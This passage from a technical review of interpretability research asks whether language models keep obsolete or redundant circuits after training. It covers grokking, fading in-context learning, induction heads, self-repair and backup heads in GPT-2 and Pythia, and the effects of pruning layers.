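Grokking networks see the same few thousand examples at every step, so they can lower their loss by memorising them. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network new five-digit sums at each step, its loss on the training data and on unseen sums fell together, so there was no separate memorising stage to undo. The same happened with addition modulo 113 when the network trained on at least 60% of the pairs. Language models see little of their text more than once, so they have less opportunity to build memorising circuits, though they do memorise some passages.

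Weight decay was also far stronger in these experiments than in Llama 2's training. Matched by the number of half-lives of decay, the 4,600 steps of cleanup correspond to about 150,000 steps at Llama 2's peak learning rate, and the full replacement to about 420,000. Llama 2's whole schedule was equivalent to about 275,000 such steps. By this comparison, a language model's training is long enough to remove a circuit whose replacement formed early, but too short to repeat the whole process at the arithmetic network's pace.

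Weight decay is also almost unopposed when training loss is near zero, but a language model's training loss never gets that low. Musat's proof requires at least as many parameters as there are output values to fit. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so it has about 20 times too few parameters even if each token counts as a single output value.

The memorised circuit was also large. It stored thousands of separate answers, and removing it sharply reduced the network's sum of squared weights. Instrumental reasoning that increased this sum by only a thousandth would be more like the near-ties between circuits in the semi-grokking experiments, some of which were still unresolved after millions of steps.

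## Following circuits through training to see whether they outlive their use

Like the networks that grokked arithmetic, language models form circuits early in training that later circuits outperform. To find out what happens to the early circuits, researchers save checkpoints during training and look for the same circuits in each one.

Training can remove a circuit, so that the network no longer performs its computation, or reuse the circuit's weights for something else. A circuit can also keep running as before, but it is vestigial only if it is no longer useful.

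### Measuring a circuit at each checkpoint

Many of these studies follow induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Anna Petrov" appears early in a text and "Anna" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Anna" and makes "Petrov" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and records at each position which token came before.

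Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured the strength of induction heads by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens. At each token in the second copy, they recorded how much attention a head gave to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A high score shows that the head performs the computation, but researchers still need ablation to test whether the computation matters.

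A head may also do more than its name suggests. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of individual heads in two-layer networks with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution to the loss. A simple rule for matching repeated tokens preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and extending the rule to longer patterns preserved another 10%. An induction head could therefore remain useful after it stopped matching patterns.

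### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can acquire this ability and then lose it while its training loss keeps falling.

Transformers with 12 layers were trained to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, so the network could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights. One test assigned new labels at random, which made the stored labels useless. Another left the unlabelled character out of the eight examples, so the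 network had no correct label to copy.

Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared first, peaked and then gradually disappeared as the network came to rely on stored labels instead. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before the peak, and so missed the decline. The input sequences almost never repeated, although the individual images did.

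The number of layers made no consistent difference. In-context learning declined more slowly when there were more characters to learn, or when some characters were moderately more common than others, as some words are in ordinary text. With more images of each character, it peaked higher but then declined more steeply. It also faded when the researchers replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA language models.

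With an L2 penalty on the weights, with a coefficient of up to 0.0001, in-context learning lasted until training ended instead of fading, and in some runs the stored labels faded instead. This suggests that copying from the context needs smaller weights than storing thousands of labels. With stronger penalties, in-context learning faded again, and the network never learned to use stored labels without help from the context. Weight decay on the MLP layers or the image encoder also helped preserve in-context learning, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not.

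Gradient descent can therefore remove a working strategy without any weight decay. Either strategy could solve the training task, so the difference in loss that led to the removal was probably small. But the networks had a better strategy available and trained for far more steps than a large language model such as Chinchilla.

### Reuse of the old circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a two-layer, attention-only network. Each input now had two labelled images before the unlabelled one. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It had memorised which label belonged to the unlabelled image, but it could produce that label only by finding it in the input and copying it.

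Swapping the two labels in the input showed which strategy was dominant. A network that learns from context gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label from training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000, and the balance shifted gradually to the hybrid.

The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same through this change. When the researchers replaced the second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training, the networks behaved much the same, except at the very start of training. The important change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Training removed the previous-token computation and reused the rest of the circuit.

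The strategies also helped each other form. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from a network that used the hybrid strategy. Second-layer weights from a network that had trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked if they were taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Later weights were too specialised. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged.

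At the end of training, the two-layer network still used two serial steps where one would have been enough. A one-layer network learned the hybrid strategy just as well, but the two-layer network depended heavily on both layers. When the researchers removed the first layer's influence on where the second-layer heads attended, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (guessing would give 50%). The extra step may not have taken capacity from other computation, since the first layer was needed for little else.

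Singh and colleagues summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model with the loss

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α|a|²|d|²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy. The vector a belongs only to in-context learning and d only to the hybrid strategy, and the two strategies share their other parameters. The constant μ gives in-context learning a lasting disadvantage, because even when E₁ is zero, the loss stays above zero unless E₂ is also zero. The last term raises the loss when the network has both strategies at once. In simulations with μ and α at 0.1, a grew almost to its full value and then returned to zero as the slower d developed. When μ was zero, in-context learning persisted and d disappeared.

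In this model, a vestigial circuit would require weak or no competition. Once the hybrid strategy is perfect, E₂ is zero, and the first term no longer has a gradient with respect to a. Only the competition term still shrinks a, with a gradient of 2α|d|²a. With a tenth of the competition, a would take about ten times as long to fade, and without any it would stay indefinitely.

The competition term is an assumption, but the 2023 experiments provide some evidence for it. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. Width helped networks that could only store labels, but did not consistently help networks that could only learn from context. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the slower decline to weaker competition for space in the residual stream. If they are right, networks with more spare space would keep obsolete circuits longer.

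The disadvantage μ plausibly arises because the original task required the network to match different images of the same character, which it could never do perfectly. When the researchers put an exact copy of the last image among the labelled examples, in-context learning persisted in both the two-layer and the 12-layer networks.

### Several heads for one job

Networks can also keep more copies of a circuit than they need. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention network on a similar task. They randomized the labels in every sequence, so the network had to learn from context, and they didn't use dropout, which would have rewarded redundancy. All eight heads in the second layer still became induction heads to some degree.

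The complete network was 99.99% accurate. The strongest head alone reached about 98%, and so did the other seven together. Deleting any one of those seven made almost no difference, so an ordinary ablation study would have made each look useless, although several solved the task well on their own.

The researchers then trained networks with only one active head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads learned the task to near-perfect accuracy when trained alone, but more slowly than the full set. The extra heads therefore sped up learning, and they remained afterwards. They still contribute to the computation, so they are not vestigial, but the network could have learned the task without them. They resemble the copies a and b that gradient descent left at 0.7 and 0.3.

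### Heads that change jobs

Yin and Steinhardt found that some attention heads in public language models change function during training. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

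This looks like reuse, with the simpler computation serving as a step towards the more complex one. Alternatively, the heads may perform both computations, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks the model had to infer from examples.

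Many other induction heads never changed. They lost most of their importance for these tasks but still helped with ordinary prediction. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on the tasks about as little as ablating random heads. But the ablation also reduced how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it reduced this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size.

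### Checkpoint studies of public language models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple language tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to work out that if John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the recipient is Mary. For each connection at each checkpoint, they estimated how the answer would change if that connection carried its value from a slightly altered sentence. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

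Individual heads gained and lost functions while performance stayed stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as Thursday to Friday, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer strengthened. The overall method for identifying the recipient did not change. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, but the components for choosing a gendered pronoun changed considerably even late in training.

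Later studies report different amounts of persistence, partly because they measure different things. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found that the neurons responsible for a behaviour kept changing after the behaviour had settled. It cites work by Wang and colleagues on OLMo-7B, in which the top 1% of neurons for particular facts overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. But it also cites Nandan and colleagues, who found that over 80% of the neurons that recur across differently seeded GPT-2 models persisted from step 100,000 to step 300,000.

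Some apparent turnover may come from the methods used to find circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two such methods to the same tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks. One method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Ablating another task's circuit also hurt accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. A component that drops out of a measured circuit may therefore be just as active as before.

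### What would prove a circuit vestigial

Proving that a circuit has outlived its use would require measurements at two or more checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, ablating the circuit should raise the training loss by more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. Li and Subramani used this control for task accuracy. At the later checkpoint, the circuit should still perform its original computation, but ablating it should no longer raise the loss. Researchers would also have to ablate the circuit together with whatever replaced it, in case the circuit has become a backup.

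| State of the circuit at the later checkpoint | Original computation still runs | Effect of ablation on training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | No | None |
| Reused | No | Rises |
| Still useful | Yes | Rises |
| Backup | Yes | Rises mainly if the replacement is ablated too |
| Vestigial | Yes | No rise, with or without the replacement |

Researchers have to measure the loss over the whole training distribution, including rare kinds of text. They can compare the intact and ablated networks on the same tokens, so the earlier formula for the number of tokens applies. If the per-token difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, they would need about 44 million independent tokens for a benefit of 30 millionths of a nat to equal two standard errors.

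Even a vestigial circuit might help later learning. Researchers could test this by continuing to train two copies of the network, one with the circuit and one without it. They did something similar in the 2024 experiments on induction heads, where they disabled heads throughout training.

Some methods cannot distinguish vestigial circuits, which the network still computes but no longer uses, from removed ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) classifies features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular properties of the text, as emerging, maintained or vanishing according to their causal effect, so a vestigial feature could count as vanishing. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) comes closer to the necessary test by matching features across seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, then ablating the persistent ones together to see whether the network depends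 on them.

None of the studies described here demonstrates a vestigial circuit. This is weak evidence that training removes such circuits, because none of the studies applied the full test. For example, Tigges and colleagues did not establish whether the head that stopped copying names had another function afterwards or none at all.

The closest candidates for circuits that outlived their use are two attention heads in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Three heads in layer 7 contributed to one task during pretraining. One helped early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two slightly improved performance on the task, but they may still have lowered the loss on other text.

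## Backup components and self-repair in trained language models

Deleting an important component from a language model often does surprisingly little damage, because later components change their output and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It could be evidence that training leaves wasted computation in place, since a network never loses components in normal use and so has no need for backups. But the backups' computation isn't wasted if it also does something useful while the network is intact.

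### The name circuit in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the name task that Tigges and colleagues later followed through training. The model is given a sentence about Mary and John that stops after "John gave a drink to", and it should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output, while other heads reduce their attention to "John".

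Wang and colleagues measured performance in logits, the scores a network gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. The correct name scored an average of 3.56 logits more than the other name, which makes it about 35 times as likely.

They then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now copied the name, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential of them backup heads. Four closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to the repeated name.

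Part of the recovery came from heads that raised the correct name's score more after the ablation. Another part came from two heads that normally lower this score. One lowered it less, and the other began to raise it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused the backups, since it favors redundancy. They also thought SGD was unlikely to select perfectly redundant components, but noted that components can easily look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data.

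### The Hydra effect

Dropout cannot fully explain self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. Apart from a final rescaling, a network's logits are the sum of contributions from all its layers, and a layer's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

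When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When it was layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response, and nearly all of that response came from MLPs lowering the logit less.

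McGrath and colleagues write that self-repair "appears to be a waste of parameters" because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that backups might help during training, if training occasionally breaks components by accident. The parameters would be wasted only if the compensating components do nothing useful in the intact network, which the experiment did not test.

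### Repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about two people make up a tiny part of a language model's training data. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair on general text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They ablated one head at a time and focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

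Many heads in later layers showed self-repair when ablated, but the repair was incomplete, so the average score of the correct token still fell somewhat. Repair for the same head varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some self-repair happens without backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the removed head supplied 0.5. If the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the remaining 14.5 becomes roughly 14.8, which recovers more than half of the loss. On average, this rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as rough because the percentages varied so widely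 that they had to cap them at 0 and 100.

A few neurons supplied much of the remaining repair. When the researchers ablated one late head in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer often compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In a smaller Pythia model, most of the leading repair neurons lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The leading neurons varied with the text, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

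Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation puts a network into states that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block from a vision model with making same-sized changes unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not the size of the change, which suggests that not all self-repair is a side effect of ablation.

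### Opposition in the intact network

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score in GPT-2 Small has a general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

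This suppression also explains part of the self-repair, because the head has nothing to suppress when the name movers no longer predict "Mary". The two opposing heads together accounted for 39% of the repair in the name task. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are missing than when the name movers have already copied it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition already active in the intact network. An ordinary ablation can't establish this because it compares only two states, so a component that switches on when the signal fails may look the same as one that always responds in proportion to the signal. The researchers therefore varied the signal gradually.

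They asked four instruction-tuned models (versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that separated the two answers. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin. The dose λ sets the activation to

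midpoint + λ × half the difference = 5 + 3λ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value of 8. A dose of 0 sets it to 5, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the false statement. Ablating the neuron by setting it to zero would be a dose of −1.67, well past a complete reversal. Ordinary ablations therefore apply different doses to different prompts, without the researcher choosing them.

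At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured a later neuron's contribution to the correct answer. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the twin statement, where they had dosed the earlier neuron in the opposite direction, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell. In Gemma, one neuron in layer 38 contributed −2.1 logits in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the earlier signal, this neuron's contribution rose to +3.9. An ordinary ablation would have made the neuron look like a backup that had just become active.

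Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions of most later components followed a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the earlier signal and γ is the strength of the response. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, so they worked against the signal, and for the other 16 it was positive. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses to within a median of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the same law, and all seven had negative slopes.

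Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure suggests. But Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal in one or two neurons, which need not shrink the residual stream, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads, which usually does.

Apart from the name circuit, the evidence covers one true-or-false task at one position in the text. The researchers chose components whose output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, where many ordinary ablations fall.

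A real backup can also fit the law. A component with an own contribution of 2 and a slope of −2 contributes nothing in the intact network and 2 logits when the signal is gone. Most people would call this component a backup, even though it follows the straight line perfectly. The experiments show that the link between the components exists before any ablation, but they don't show that every compensating component affects the output before then.

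### Backup and opposition as models grow

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism contributes to the name task. When they removed ten of the heads that retrieve the name in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, a net change in all the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for nearly all the rest. The 0.51 may include the effect of other components opposing the name less strongly, so it doesn't measure backup alone.

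They then removed a similar contribution from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They repeated the ablation with the main backup heads held at their normal output, so those heads could not respond, and then again with the copy-suppression heads held fixed too. In the table, a negative fall means the correct name's lead grew after the ablation.

| Parameters | Contribution removed (logits) | Fall in the correct name's lead | Fall with backup heads held fixed | Fall with both held fixed |
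|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. Part of the reason is that copy suppression was weaker in the larger models, so easing it could repair less of the damage. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy suppression lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the lead's final value. In the largest model it lowered the lead by only 0.2 logits. Preventing the backup heads from responding in the largest model still increased the damage by 0.30 logits, but the response was spread over many more heads. One head supplied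 at least 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 34 heads in the largest.

If self-repair came from spare capacity, the larger models should have shown more self-repair, because they had more parameters for the same amount of training text. They showed less, which is slight evidence against that explanation, though it comes from a single task.

### From repair to waste

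Ablating the backup heads in an otherwise intact network and measuring the loss on ordinary text would test whether they are wasted. Ablating the name movers shows only what the backups do in a damaged network.

McDougall and colleagues did this for the copy-suppression head, and the loss rose. The head appears to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose one word is correct 70% of the time and only one other word is possible. A model that gives the first word a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.93 nats, while one that gives it 70% has a loss of 0.61. A head that reduces overconfidence can therefore reduce the average loss even though it lowers the score of the right answer in most cases. When McDougall and colleagues removed the head's direct contribution, GPT-2 Small went from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They suggest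 that the head may have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, and do not claim that it formed to improve calibration.

The backup heads also seem to have ordinary uses. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in other text while the name movers were intact. They suggest that many components read the model's current prediction and reduce the remaining error. On this account, a later head adds little when an earlier one has already supplied the name but supplies it when the earlier one is missing, so self-repair is a by-product of useful error correction. The account does not apply to every component, since heads that perform basic operations, such as induction heads, do not seem to show self-repair.

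A backup that is never used during training is also unlikely to persist. If a head matters only when another component fails, the loss on the intact network produces no gradient to maintain it, so weight decay would gradually erase it. A backup that still works late in training has therefore probably been useful on some of the training data, unless it lost its use only recently or training used little weight decay.

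It can also be useful for several components to do the same job if their errors differ. If four heads estimate the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, their average has a quarter of the error variance of a single head. Removing one head raises that to a third. The model might still give the right answer on nearly every test sentence, so the head would look redundant, but the model's loss would rise a little. Liu and colleagues' finding that most layers seem to average out one another's errors suggests that this kind of redundancy is common. Exact copies, like a and b in the earlier example, don't have this benefit because their errors are identical.

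The strongest remaining candidate for waste is work that a network does and then partly undoes. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. They suggest that copy suppression develops to correct this overshoot. The two broadly rose and fell together across training checkpoints, but the researchers did not manipulate either one. A network that produced the right confidence directly could use the suppression heads for something else. The lead did not overshoot in the two largest models, so some networks evidently do this task without overshooting and correcting. But the same suppression may correct real mistakes on other text, and calling it waste in the smaller models would require showing that they could drop it without increasing their loss.

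## Layers, heads and neurons that can be removed from trained models

Engineers also look for unneeded computation, because a smaller language model is cheaper to run. They prune trained networks by permanently removing weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Some models can lose a quarter of their layers and still answer knowledge questions about as well as before. But their loss usually rises by far more than the 30 millionths of a nat that a thousandth of the parameters is worth, so the steady scores don't show that training leaves a lot of waste in place.

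### Deletion and retraining

Deleting a part without retraining shows how much the trained network relies on it. If the network is then retrained, its performance shows whether it needed the part at all. The two results can differ, as with the earlier copies a and b, where a could learn to perform b's function.

A removable part shows that training left waste in place only if it does nothing or duplicates other parts. Deleting a part that does nothing leaves the loss unchanged. Deleting a duplicate raises the loss, but retraining brings it back to its original value. If the deleted part contributed a little, some of the increase in loss remains however long the retraining lasts.

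Duplicates are hard to tell from small contributors in practice. If retraining stops early, it leaves damage that more training would have repaired. Retraining also teaches the network new things, so a fair comparison would give the intact network the same extra training. Without retraining, deleting a layer can exaggerate its importance by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, or understate it because of self-repair.

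### Removing whole layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. They then connected the layers on either side and fine-tuned the model on at most 328 million tokens of C4 to repair the connection.

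Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test made up of multiple-choice questions with four options each, stayed nearly flat until 45% to 55% of the layers had been removed from the Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. It then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing.

After fine-tuning, the loss on C4 rose steadily with the share of layers removed, with no such flat region. Gromov and colleagues describe the rise as slow, but they plot the loss as a fraction of the loss from random guessing, which for Llama 2 is about 10.4 nats. A rise of 0.001 on that scale would be invisible on a graph, yet it is about 350 times as large as 30 millionths of a nat. The comparison probably also understates the harm from pruning, since the intact models had no extra training on C4. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as any layers were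 removed.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed layers without retraining, starting with those that changed the direction of the residual stream least. The table gives their results for a compressed version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with the rise in loss calculated from the perplexities.

| Layers left | MMLU score (%) | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
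| 32 (intact) | 43.17 | 8.03 | 0 |
| 31 | 42.88 | 8.37 | 0.04 |
| 29 | 42.31 | 9.44 | 0.16 |
| 27 | 43.17 | 11.42 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 41.68 | 22.29 | 1.02 |
| 23 | 43.35 | 40.78 | 1.63 |

With nine layers removed, the model scored slightly higher on MMLU than the intact model, although its typical probability for the correct next token had fallen to a fifth of its original value. Removing a single layer raised the loss by about 0.042 nats. MMLU could not have detected that increase, because a score near 43% on roughly 14,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The MMLU score also depends only on which of four answers the model ranks highest, whereas the loss depends on the probability of every correct token.

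Removing layers does more harm on tasks that require the model to write. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from the uncompressed model, its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Replacing the missing layers with small MLPs and retraining raised the score only to 4.89.

Later work found the same contrast in newer models. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 models, then fine-tuned them on answers generated by the intact models. The Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarising.

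In a more favourable test, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems. Llama solved 79.3% of the test problems before pruning, 0.9% after pruning and 51.5% after retraining. Qwen's scores were 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2%. Mistral solved 46.1% before pruning and only 11.3% after retraining. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible, since they had neither the data nor the computing power of pretraining. But they also tested a Llama model that had been trained on about 94 billion tokens after losing half its layers, and it retained only about half of the original GSM8K performance.

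The researchers removed one layer at a time and asked the models for immediate answers to basic sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Llama's accuracy fell substantially when the missing layer was near the middle, so some layers do work that the rest of the network can't immediately replace. Removing others, including a few early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, made little difference to any of the tasks.

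Small recent models may also lose accuracy on knowledge tests after less pruning. In *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026), removing 25% of Qwen3-4B with Men and colleagues' method cut its MMLU score from 71.2% to 25.2%, no better than guessing. Which layers look removable depends on the test. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which how redundant Llama and Qwen layers appeared changed substantially with the objective used to measure redundancy.

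Mixture-of-experts models show a similar contrast between tasks. Their layers contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight, and *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tested it with fewer. With six experts, the model kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions and a slightly larger share on mathematics and code. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge but only 13.5% on mathematics and code.

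### Whether models use their depth

Deep layers may be easy to remove because other layers depend little on their output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changed the residual stream. The changes became much smaller about halfway through the network, then grew again in the last few layers.

Skipping a single layer in the second half of the model hardly changed what the layers after it computed, and it had little effect on the predictions for later tokens. But these second-half layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. They seem to make separate small corrections to the final probabilities.

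Csordás and colleagues found that the model did not make more use of its later layers when mathematics problems were harder or questions needed more facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads a similar computation over more steps. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most layers do similar work.

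Layers that refine a model's probability distribution reduce the training loss, because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for every token. Csordás and colleagues think it seems wasteful for a model to spend half its layers this way, since most practical tasks depend only on the few likeliest tokens. A small experiment of theirs supports the view that models do this because of the pretraining objective. Networks trained to predict only the answers to mathematics problems used more of their layers on the answers than networks also trained to predict the questions, whose wording is unpredictable.

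*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes also under-use their depth, across training methods and task difficulties, though it describes some of its measures as unstable.

Longer training does not generally make individual layers less important. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped single layers at five checkpoints in each of five models and counted how often this changed the model's most likely next token. They tested some models on several kinds of text, for 11 combinations of model and text. The average effect of skipping a layer grew during training in eight combinations and shrank in the three that involved OLMo-2 7B. In that model, skipping one layer still changed 13.1% of the top predictions on general text at the end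 of training, down from 14.6% at the first checkpoint.

### Normalisation and weak layers

The usual explanation for weak deep layers is the placement of normalisation. In most current models each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original, an arrangement called pre-norm. At the start of training, all the layers' outputs have about the same size. If they point in unrelated directions, the stream's length after l layers is proportional to √l, so the next layer changes it by a fraction of about

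1/√l

This is 50% after 4 layers but 11% after 80. The model could compensate by learning larger weights in its later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. Weight decay may therefore help produce weak layers without removing them.

*Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Sun and colleagues on what they call the "curse of depth". In their account, the variance of the residual stream can grow exponentially with depth, and deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged. *IMU-1* (2026) applies a remedy from that work, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l so that the stream grows more slowly.

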